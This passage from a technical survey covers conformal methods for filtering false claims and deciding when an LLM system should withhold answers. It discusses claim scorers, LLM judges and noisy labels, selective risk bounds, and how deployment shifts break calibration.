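The simplest scorer is a language model that states its confidence in a claim, with or without seeing the source text. This takes at least one call per claim. A related score uses the probability the generating model assigned to the claim's words, which requires access to the model's internals.

Agreement among samples, which Mohri and Hashimoto used, measures how often the model repeats a claim when it answers the same question again. It works well on short questions. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it on Llama 3B Instruct's answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. A score based on how closely the sampled answers agreed in meaning ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time. AlignScore, a small model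 that rates how well a text supports a claim, did so 65% of the time. In a retrieval system, however, the model generates every sample from the same passages, so one bad passage can produce the same wrong answer every time.

Embedding similarity, the basis of Conformal-RAG, takes little compute but measures closeness of topic. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, cited to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The claim shares its subject and most of its vocabulary with the source, so an embedding would probably place them close together even though they contradict each other.

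Entailment models directly classify whether a source supports or contradicts a claim. A sentence-level scorer compares the claim with each sentence of the source and combines the results. One "conservative" version rejects a claim if the model labels any sentence as contradicting it, so one wrong label can remove a true claim. Sentence-level scoring also misses support that is spread across sentences. For example, if one sentence in a handbook gives full-time staff sixteen weeks of leave and another gives part-time staff the same amount, neither alone supports the claim that part-time staff get sixteen weeks. A document-level scorer processes the whole text at once and can, in principle, combine the two sentences.

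### Which scorers keep more

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compares many of these options on the same task. For self-reported confidence on FActScore biographies, asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging five ratings also helped. True-or-false ratings likely did worse because they give all accepted claims the same score, so the threshold must keep or delete them together. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or highlight its evidence did not reliably improve results.

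Larger Llama 3 models scored claims better than smaller ones, but size didn't consistently help in the SmolLM2 family, and larger Qwen3 models did worse. At a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B preserved enough correct information to answer the question about equally often on all three datasets.

On the biographies, a document-level entailment model built on DeBERTa, with 184 million parameters, matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims and returned fewer empty responses, perhaps because steps in a derivation seldom appear in a reference text. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, an earlier study, found that language models given the reference kept more true claims and were generally more robust, but entailment let through the fewest false claims when the researchers planted hallucinations. Since no type of scorer is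 best in every case, a team has to compare them on its own kind of question.

The case for entailment is stronger on computation, though Chen and colleagues overstate it slightly when they put the saving at more than a hundredfold. They estimate that processing 2,000 tokens takes $4.9 \times 10^{11}$ operations for DeBERTa, $1.44 \times 10^{13}$ for gpt-oss-20b and $3.28 \times 10^{13}$ for Qwen3-8B. For a single rating, gpt-oss-20b therefore needs 29 times as many operations as DeBERTa, and Qwen3-8B needs 67 times as many. The saving over gpt-oss-20b passes a hundredfold only if the language model rates each claim five times, as averaging requires.

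### What a mistaken judge does to the guarantee

Labelling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so many teams use a language model as the judge. Feng and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the automatic labels are correct on the calibration data. Without that assumption, calibration controls only how often the filtered answer contains a claim that the judge would reject.

A bound on the true error follows in one step. If a filtered answer contains a false claim, either the judge would reject at least one of the kept claims or it would accept them all. Therefore

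$$P(\text{false claim kept}) \le \underbrace{P(\text{judge rejects a kept claim})}_{\le\, \alpha} + \underbrace{P(\text{false claim kept, judge accepts all})}_{\varepsilon} \le \alpha + \varepsilon .$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon = 4\%$, the true error is at most 14%.

The quantity $\varepsilon$ is a share of answers, while studies of judges usually report errors per claim. If answers keep five claims on average, and 1% of all kept claims are false ones that the judge accepts, $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 5%. The false claims that survive a filter are also unusual, because the scorer has rated them highly. If the same model scores and labels the claims, it is likely to make the same errors in both steps, and a miss rate measured on ordinary claims will underestimate the miss rate on the surviving ones.

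True claims that the judge wrongly rejects don't appear in the bound, but they raise the threshold, so the filter removes more content. With scorer A in the earlier table, if the judge rejects the true claim rated 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the filter deletes everything. If the judge instead accepts the false claim rated 0.50, the threshold drops to 0.45 and the filter keeps that claim.

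### How accurate the judges are

Recent tests suggest that good judges agree with people on roughly nine claims in ten. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, measured accuracies between 90.7% and 91.5% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek model was the most accurate and cost about a fortieth as much as GPT-5.5. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with human annotators on 80–95% of claims.

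For a conformal guarantee, whether the remaining errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections matters more than their number. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claim and source, many of them with planted errors. The judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the supported claims. They caught about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as wrong attributions and understated figures, and nearly all of the negations. Judges like these would discard a lot of true content but add fairly little to $\varepsilon$. However, the test used a single artificial report in which the sources supported only 18.4% of the claims, and errors that a model makes naturally may be harder to spot than planted ones. In the audit of generative search, Grok 4.1 Fast wrongly accepted more claims than it wrongly rejected, with 14 unsupported claims accepted and 6 supported ones rejected in one annotator's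 sample of 102.

An average can also hide errors on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), six language models checked 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

People sometimes disagree so much that the right label is unclear. To check their judge, gpt-5-nano, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 biography claims. The judge agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The judge is therefore about as good as one student, but its labels aren't reliable enough to take a 95% guarantee at face value.

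### Calibrating on noisy labels

Statisticians have studied how wrong calibration labels affect conformal prediction in general. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels usually make the method err on the side of caution, with exceptions for adversarial noise.

*IntroConformal* (2026) shows the drawback of that caution. The paper filters claims in image descriptions generated by LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model. The researchers flipped a random share of the calibration labels, recalibrated, and measured errors against the true labels.

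| Labels flipped | True risk | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.054 | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.012 | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 67.8% |
| 15% | Below 0.001 | 77.1% |

The system abstained about twice as often when 5% of the labels were wrong. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates a language model's choices between pairs of responses, had a similar result. The risk stayed below the 10% limit at every noise level, but many configurations accepted almost no judgements when 20% of the labels were flipped.

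Label noise is not always safe, because it can move the threshold in either direction. Random flips mark some highly rated true claims as false, which raises the threshold. A lenient judge marks some false claims as true, which lowers it. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves bounds for general label contamination and shows that coverage can be above or below the target, depending on the pattern of mistakes.

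A team that knows the pattern of labelling mistakes can correct for them. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses noisy labels and a known noise level to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given. The method assumes that, for a given true label, mistakes don't depend on the input. That seems doubtful for a judge of claims, which will miss a subtly wrong date far more often than a flat negation.

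### A supported claim can still be false

Teams building retrieval systems usually ask the judge whether a text supports the claim, and even a perfect judge can answer only that question. Chen and colleagues, for instance, define a claim as factual in their labelling prompt if the reference text supports it well, and instruct the judge to answer "false" when in doubt.

Fadeeva and colleagues measured support and truth separately. They collected long answers from four small models to 76 questions, split them into claims, and labelled whether the retrieved passages supported each claim and whether it was true according to outside sources. About 90% of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 35–45% of them. For Llama 3B Instruct, these figures imply that at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true. The gap arises partly because the prompt asked the models to draw equally on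 the passages and their own knowledge. But a filter calibrated on support would delete most of these true but unsupported claims.

Their automatic labels also show why the two kinds of labelling mistake need different checks. When GPT-4o with web search labelled a claim true, it was right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. The researchers rechecked all the claims labelled "false" or "unverifiable" by hand, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91%. For a conformal filter, that review would recover lost content but leave $\varepsilon$ unchanged, because nobody rechecked the claims labelled true, which include all the false claims that GPT-4o had accepted.

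To score claims for truth, Fadeeva and colleagues split the probability by whether the passages support the claim:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{supported}) + P(\text{unsupported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupported}).$$

AlignScore estimates the probability of support. On long answers, the other two terms are estimated by the probability the generating model gave the claim, with the passages in the prompt for supported claims and without them for unsupported ones. The split is useful because a score that detects support well can fail to detect truth. On Llama's long answers, AlignScore ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 86% of the time, but among unsupported claims it ranked true above false only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The combined score did better than its parts but remained weak. Its average precision at finding Llama's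 false claims was 0.14, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. Fitting it also requires labelled claims, which can't be reused for conformal calibration.

The opposite case, a claim that is supported but false, is more dangerous. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible mistakes, such as altered dates and names. AlignScore then scored −0.03 at deciding which answers to reject, where 0 is random. The model's confidence in the answer, measured without the passages, scored 0.41 because it still reflected what the model had learned in training.

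A wrong source therefore adds a third term to the bound. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that the filtered answer keeps a false claim that the source supports, and let $\varepsilon$ now cover only false claims that the source doesn't support. If the labels measure support, the probability of a false claim is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon + \sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 3%, the bound in the earlier example rises from 14% to 17%. Calibration against the same documents cannot reveal $\sigma$, because the false claims it covers are labelled as supported.

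In the parental-leave example, the claim that the line manager approves the request came from an old edition of the handbook. A judge that checks claims against the retrieved passages labels it true, while a judge that uses only the current edition labels it false, which raises the threshold. Even the second judge's labels can become outdated, so Niwa and colleagues attach a reference time to every label. If the company extends parental leave to eighteen weeks and nobody updates the files, the system will keep telling staff that they get sixteen. The judge will accept that claim, and measured factuality will stay on target.

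## Deciding when to withhold the whole answer

Deleting claims can't fix every answer. If the retriever finds only an outdated handbook, everything the assistant writes about parental leave may be wrong, and the employee is better off with no answer than with a shortened one. An abstention rule gives the whole answer one score and withholds it if the score is too low.

Such a rule can limit two different error rates, which people often confuse. Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, answers 200 and gets 40 of those wrong. Only 4% of all queries receive a wrong answer, but 20% of the answers given are wrong. The 4% is the overall error rate and the 20% is the selective risk, and the answer rate connects them:

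$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{overall error rate}}{\text{answer rate}} = \frac{0.04}{0.20} = 0.20 .$$

People who rely on a system's answers experience its selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions it answers. A system that always abstains has an overall error rate of zero, so it meets any target for that rate, just as a claim filter can meet its target by returning empty responses. Selective risk is undefined when a system gives no answers, so a guarantee on it doesn't ensure that the system answers anything. Either guarantee therefore needs to be reported with the answer rate.

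### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the overall error rate. Their system writes one main answer by always choosing the most probable next word, then samples ten more answers with some randomness. The score measures how many of the ten agree with the main answer, and they compute it in two ways:

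- For the match count, the model rates the similarity of the main answer and each sample, with the question in view. Pairs rated above a cut-off count as matches.
- For the expected match count, the model reads all ten samples in one prompt and gives a probability for each possible number of matches. The score is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. This needs fewer calls and gives a finer scale, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities.

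Abstaining more often can never add a wrong answer, so the overall error rate is monotone and conformal risk control applies directly.

Calibration also requires a way to tell which answers are right. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use an automatic match function that compares each answer with a reference. Any wrong answers it accepts add to the error bound, as mistakes in judging claims do. A higher cut-off for the match function lets fewer wrong answers through, so the researchers calibrate that cut-off too, using 100 pairs checked by hand.

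On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the function measures the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. It made no mistakes on the 100 pairs, so the measured error rate is at most about one percentage point too low on average. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, some answers are long, and word overlap made 13 mistakes. Similarity ratings from the language model reduced this to four. That leaves a margin of five points, so a 5% target guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 10%.

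The table shows results for a Gemini Pro model from 2023, with the largest calibration sets (3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA). The last column is the overall error rate divided by the answer rate.

| Dataset and target | Score | Questions unanswered | Overall error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
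| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | No answers |

Every row meets its target. On Temporal Sequences, agreement among samples worked much better than the probability the model gave its own answer, which is not very informative for long answers. On TriviaQA, however, halving the target made the answers users would see less reliable. At the 10% target, the system withheld 65% of its answers and still got about one in five of the rest wrong, roughly the same error rate as when it answered almost everything. The match count did even worse. It takes only eleven values, and even full agreement probably left too many wrong answers, so the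 system met its target by never answering.

### Limiting selective risk

Selective risk is harder to calibrate because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, take a separate statistical bound at each threshold. Suppose that at threshold $t$ the system would answer $m$ of the calibration questions and get $w$ of them wrong. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution, $w$ follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit on that risk:

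$$\hat R^{+}(t) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(m,R) \le w) \ge \delta\} .$$

The upper bound is the highest risk at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is at least $\delta$. With 200 answers, a 10% risk limit and 95% confidence, a threshold passes if it produces at most 12 errors.

That figure applies to a single threshold fixed in advance, but a team will want to search for the threshold that answers the most questions. The formal rule in *COIN* accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. Taken literally, the rule accepts no threshold, because the strictest ones answer too few questions to pass. Even with no errors, the limit falls below 10% only after 29 answers. The practical version takes the loosest threshold that passes, which gives unsafe thresholds many chances to pass by luck.

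*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) fixes this by applying a Bonferroni correction over candidate thresholds chosen in advance. With 100 candidates, the number of errors allowed among 200 answers falls from 12 to 7. The paper's theorem is a better basis for an implementation than its pseudocode, which leaves out the correction and takes its candidates from the calibration scores. Fixed-sequence testing reduces the number of allowed errors by less, if it starts at a threshold where the system answers enough questions.

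*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) controls a similar quantity on average. The method trains a predictor of whether an output meets the user's criterion, then selects outputs whose predicted scores pass a data-dependent threshold. The selection uses conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as CiteGuard does for claims. On average, at least the prescribed share of the selected outputs meets the criterion. Because Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-values of a whole batch, the method suits reports processed overnight better than a live assistant.

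On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a 15% risk limit, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers and Conformal Alignment kept 49%. The comparison favors COIN because *COIN* recorded the share of correct answers kept as zero in any trial where the test error rate exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment controls only the average error, so it will often exceed the limit in single trials even when its guarantee holds. The same scoring probably explains why, with Vicuna-13B, a looser bound kept 92% of correct answers and Clopper–Pearson kept 79%, although a looser bound should keep fewer.

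### A less cautious rule, and a gap in its proof

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, also seek a guarantee on average, but for queries that arrive one at a time. Let $S$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be 1 if it answers wrongly. Selective risk is $\mathbb{E}[Z]/\mathbb{E}[S]$, so keeping it within $\alpha$ is equivalent to the linear constraint

$$\mathbb{E}[Z - \alpha S] \le 0 .$$

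The rule chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of wrong answers on the calibration set, plus one, is at most $\alpha$ times the number of answers. For 200 answers and a 10% limit, it allows 19 errors, while the binomial bound allows 12. In experiments, the rule stayed within its risk limits and accepted more correct answers than methods based on confidence bounds, for example 9% more on TriviaQA.

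The theorem in *LEC* requires only exchangeable data, but exchangeability alone doesn't keep the selective risk within the chosen limit. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong and its uncertainty scores are pure noise. Every threshold then has a selective risk of 20%, so with a 10% limit the system should always abstain. But the rule accepts a threshold if the ten calibration answers with the lowest uncertainty all happen to be right, which has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Whenever the system answers, it is wrong 20% of the time. Calibrations that lead to no answers don't count toward the selective risk, so it is twice the limit.

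Angelopoulos's bound for the same problem, described in the opening section, avoids the contradiction by subtracting a correction for unstable thresholds. That correction is large when the score is uninformative. The gap in the theorem may hardly matter with a good score and thousands of calibration answers, but a team can't know in advance that its score is good.

### Choosing the answer rate first

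A team can also reverse the problem by fixing how often the system answers and asking how accurate the answers will be. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a quantile of the calibration questions' uncertainty scores, which requires no labels. If $1-\alpha$ is the desired answer rate, the probability of answering is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$ by the usual ranking argument.

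For accuracy, they look at the $c$ calibration questions that the model answered correctly and find the share $1-\beta$ that the threshold would keep. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n} .$$

Suppose the model answers half of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and a threshold that lets it answer 40% of the questions keeps 70% of the correct answers. The formula gives $0.7 \times 0.5 / 0.401$, or 87%.

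However, the formula treats the calibration accuracy $c/n$ as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 50%, $c/n$ will typically be off by about five percentage points in either direction. If it comes out at 55%, the supposed lower bound rises by a tenth even though the model is no more accurate. The formula therefore estimates accuracy without guaranteeing it, but the guarantee on the answer rate still holds.

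The paper also contributes a better score, which measures how strongly the model's feed-forward layers change the internal representation of the text. Researchers think these layers store much of the model's factual knowledge. With Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, the score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, and fitting it used 80% of the labelled data. The answers given were still only 75% accurate on average over six datasets.

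### When the model is consistently wrong

Scores based on agreement share a weakness with the match count on TriviaQA. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, its agreement score is perfect. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a large share of answers, some correct and some incorrect, had an entropy near zero, and no entropy threshold can separate answers with the same entropy.

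The researchers compared entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the question to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe ranked answers better for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844, where 0.5 is chance), while entropy ranked them better for Ministral-8B (0.823 against 0.750). Because the two were only moderately correlated, the researchers combined them with a logistic regression, which usually did better than either alone.

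The gain matters most at strict error limits. On BioASQ, no threshold on entropy scores alone brought Ministral-8B's error rate down to 15% or less while letting it answer a useful share of questions. The combined score lowered this risk floor. If the risk floor is above the limit in a conformal system, calibration should return no threshold, and more calibration data won't help. The combined score didn't reliably improve on semantic entropy for a harder set of medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate. All four models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the problem may differ in frontier models.

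### Can training replace the threshold?

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" by itself. Such a model is hard to compare with a threshold because the two usually answer different numbers of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives far more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

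They therefore adjust the threshold until both systems have the same answer rate $c$, and split the selective risk into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. If $r_0$ is 40%, the system answers 80% of questions, and 80% of the withheld answers would have been errors, the selective risk is $0.50 - 0.20 = 30\%$. If training also corrects errors on a net 4% of all questions, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 5% and the risk falls to 25%.

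Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a score in between. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the starting model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL left unanswered wrong. With a threshold on semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage came from more accurate answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

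This suggested training a model only for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards. The table compares average selective risk at equal answer rates, using a correctness probe as the score.

| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Threshold on starting model | Threshold on accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, default reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
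| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The margin over TruthRL is small and comes mostly from one model, Qwen3-8B. The stronger argument for a threshold is that it can set the answer rate to any level without retraining and can be calibrated to a stated risk. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings. These tests used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without retrieval.

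A rule outside the model for withholding answers also matters when a team changes models, because training can greatly affect how often a model answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 15% of the test questions from Natural Questions after UCPO training, and 51% after TruthRL training with the default reward.

Such habits affect the selective risk even when two models answer the same share of questions correctly. Suppose each answers 60% correctly, but one answers 60% of the rest wrongly and the other only 5%, and both abstain on what remains. Their selective risks would be 28.6% and 3.2%. If a company switched from one to the other without an external rule, its error rate could change about ninefold.

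### Questions that should not get an answer

Some questions have no correct answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that a single confidence score can't detect both these questions and ordinary mistakes. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but a classifier trained on confidence ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one only 54–67% of the time. A classifier trained on the models' internal states did so 97–99% of the time.

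Most of that success was superficial, because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware use different words from the answerable ones. A classifier given only the words reached 87%. CREPE is a harder test because all its questions come from the same Reddit forum, and about a quarter contain a false presupposition. There the internal classifier reached 69–73%, the word classifier 59% and confidence 50–58%. The models answered questions with false presuppositions about as confidently as they answered sound ones.

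Telling a model to check premises made it challenge sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When Wagner used the internal classifier to choose which questions got that instruction, the share of justified challenges tripled.

He then set separate limits of 15% for answering unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, each with a binomial bound at 90% confidence. On the 8-billion-parameter model, two thresholds met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The 50% limit is very loose because the models were weak, answering only 28–42% of the answerable questions correctly. A learned combination of the two signals kept 81%, but it no longer showed which kind of error used up the allowance. On CREPE, four of the five models met the 15% limit for false premises but answered only 9–25% of the sound questions.

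### Missing and conflicting evidence

Users can ask a retrieval system questions whose answers aren't in its documents. If an employee asks who approves parental leave for contractors and the files never mention contractors, the model may apply the rule for staff, and may do so in every answer sampled.

Joren and colleagues' notion of sufficient context, introduced with the passage filters, describes this case. The models in their tests often answered correctly even when the context was insufficient, so a system that always abstains on such questions loses some correct answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions lack sufficient context and the model would answer 40% of those correctly. Abstaining on all 400 would prevent 240 wrong answers but also lose 160 right ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined a judgement of sufficiency with the model's confidence and put the threshold on the combined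 score. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

Any of the selective-risk methods can calibrate such a combined score, as long as the team fits the score on questions outside the calibration set. The calibration set also has to include questions with missing evidence about as often as they occur in service, which Jenkins and Cardei's VitaminC data did not. A team could also use Wagner's separate limits, one for answers given without sufficient context and one for wrong answers given with it. The system could then tell the employee whether the files don't cover the question or the answer is merely doubtful.

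Conflicting documents can make an agreement score misleadingly high or low. Suppose the current handbook gives sixteen weeks of leave and an old edition gives twelve. If the model always follows whichever passage comes first, every sample agrees, even if that passage is the old one. If the samples split between the two figures, the score falls and the system abstains, although the employee would learn more from seeing both figures with their dates. Separate thresholds for supporting and refuting passages can reveal the disagreement. Calibration limits answers that omit the disagreement only if the team labels those answers wrong.

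## How deployment breaks the match with calibration data

Many experiments in which conformal filters met their targets split one shuffled pool of queries into calibration and test sets. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, Rehman and Yeh generated each answer once and randomly split the same answers 100 times. Such tests can't measure how a filter performs when later queries, documents or software differ from those used in calibration.

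Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) showed in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* that shuffling data can hide how often conformal intervals miss the true value. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a 90% coverage target. The intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time when the data were used in the order they arrived, and 89.9% of the time after the same data were shuffled. Most of the shortfall came in one long stretch when transfers were unusually noisy, so coverage during that stretch was below 85.2%.

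### How each change moves the conformal score

A threshold $\hat q$ fails on a new query when the query's conformal score is above $\hat q$. *Continual Calibration* (2026), a paper on repeatedly fine-tuned language models, therefore expresses the loss of coverage as the share of old conformal scores at or below $\hat q$ minus the share of new ones. Changes in the distribution of scores that leave this share the same don't affect coverage.

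In the parental-leave example, the scorer gave 0.9 to the true claim about length, 0.6 to the true claim about pay and 0.7 to the false claim about approval. Suppose the system's threshold is 0.75. The table shows how some ordinary changes could move this query's conformal score.

| Change | Effect on the answer or its ratings | Conformal score | Is 0.75 still safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False claim about approval scores 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
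| The company deletes the old handbook | The false claim disappears | Lowest possible | Yes, but far too strict |
| Leave rises to eighteen weeks and nobody updates the files | The claim of sixteen weeks becomes false, still at 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| A new embedding model gives higher similarities | Every rating rises by 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| A new generator copies the old handbook's wording | The false claim matches its source better, at 0.85 | 0.85 | No |
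| A new prompt asks for more detail | The model adds a false deadline, at 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| A new claim splitter joins pay and approval | The joint claim is false, at 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Someone uploads a page that names the wrong approver | The false claim gains a second source, at 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

A better generator can break the guarantee too. Suppose the old model makes false claims in 30% of its answers, and in a third of those answers at least one false claim scores above the threshold and passes the filter. After filtering, 10% of all answers still contain a false claim. A new model makes false claims in only 20% of its answers, but they are more plausible, and at least one passes the filter in three-quarters of those answers. The error rate after filtering rises to 15%. *Continual Calibration* reports experiments in which fine-tuning shifted a model's scores and the old threshold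 could fail badly, but a new threshold restored the same model's coverage.

A change in the mix of queries changes how often each conformal score occurs, but not the score of any given query. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains that the system needs a lower threshold when inputs become easier and a higher one when they become harder.

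Related queries can lower coverage even when nothing has changed over time. Suppose a team labels 99 queries from only 11 incidents, each of which led nine employees to ask the same question. For $\alpha = 0.10$, the team uses the 90th-lowest score as its threshold, which is the tenth-lowest of the 11 incidents' scores. A query about a new incident falls at or below that threshold with probability 10/12, or 83%, instead of the intended 90%, because the team has in effect 11 labelled examples rather than 99.

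### Different queries, or different errors on the same queries

The overall error rate depends on which queries arrive and on how often the system errs on each kind:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_g (\text{share of queries in group } g) \times (\text{error rate in group } g).$$

The system from the opening section errs on 5% of everyday queries and 55% of obscure ones, or 10% overall. If the overall rate rises to 14.5%, the share of obscure queries may have grown from 10% to 19%. Or the mix may be the same, and the error rate on everyday queries may have doubled to 10%.

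The growth in obscure queries is a covariate shift, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. The old labels are still correct, and the team can see the change in its query log without labelling anything. It can then correct the threshold by giving more weight to the calibration queries that have become more common. If the system has instead become worse at everyday queries, the query log doesn't show it, and reweighting can't help because the old labels describe answers the system no longer gives. The team has to run the current system and label its output.

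Changes to the documents, models, prompt or splitter belong to the second case. A single event often causes both. For example, when a company changes its leave policy, more employees ask about leave just as the indexed handbook goes out of date.

The distinction also depends on how much detail a team records about each query. If it records only the topic, and employees start to ask longer questions about the same topics, the system will seem to have become worse at every topic. The team would see that the mix of queries had changed if it also recorded their length.

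A method that guards against every possible change of a given size has to allow for the worst change in both the inputs and the outcomes. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes an earlier robust method for this and treats the two parts separately, which gives smaller prediction sets. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides the coverage loss into a part from the inputs and a part from the outcomes.

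### Calibrating on another model's answers

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, by Chen and colleagues, tests the effect of reusing another team's calibration set. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, answered questions from FActScore, MATH and Natural Questions. The researchers set one threshold from 50 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4 and labelled by hand, and another from 50 queries that the tested model had answered.

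With the GPT-4 examples, response factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on MATH. Some entailment scorers still met the target with Qwen3-4B but kept far fewer true claims. They did worse when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, so a scorer that meets the target under one mismatch may miss it under another.

In one calibration set, GPT-4 answered without documents and people labelled its claims. In the other, the small models had a reference text and gpt-5-nano labelled their claims. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of changing the model, the access to documents and the labeller. Small shortfalls in coverage also mean little with 50 calibration examples, because at a 90% target, true coverage varies by about four percentage points between samples of that size, even when they match the deployment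 data perfectly.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a cleaner measurement, though on reasoning without retrieval. Its method keeps the opening steps of a model's reasoning and limits how often those steps contain an error. With a target error rate of 5%, a threshold calibrated on arithmetic problems gave 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while one calibrated on GSM8K gave 5.1% on arithmetic. Jenkins and Cardei's passage thresholds also transferred better in one direction than the other between FEVER and VitaminC. A team that tested only the favourable direction would wrongly conclude that its threshold transfers.

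### False claims added to the answers

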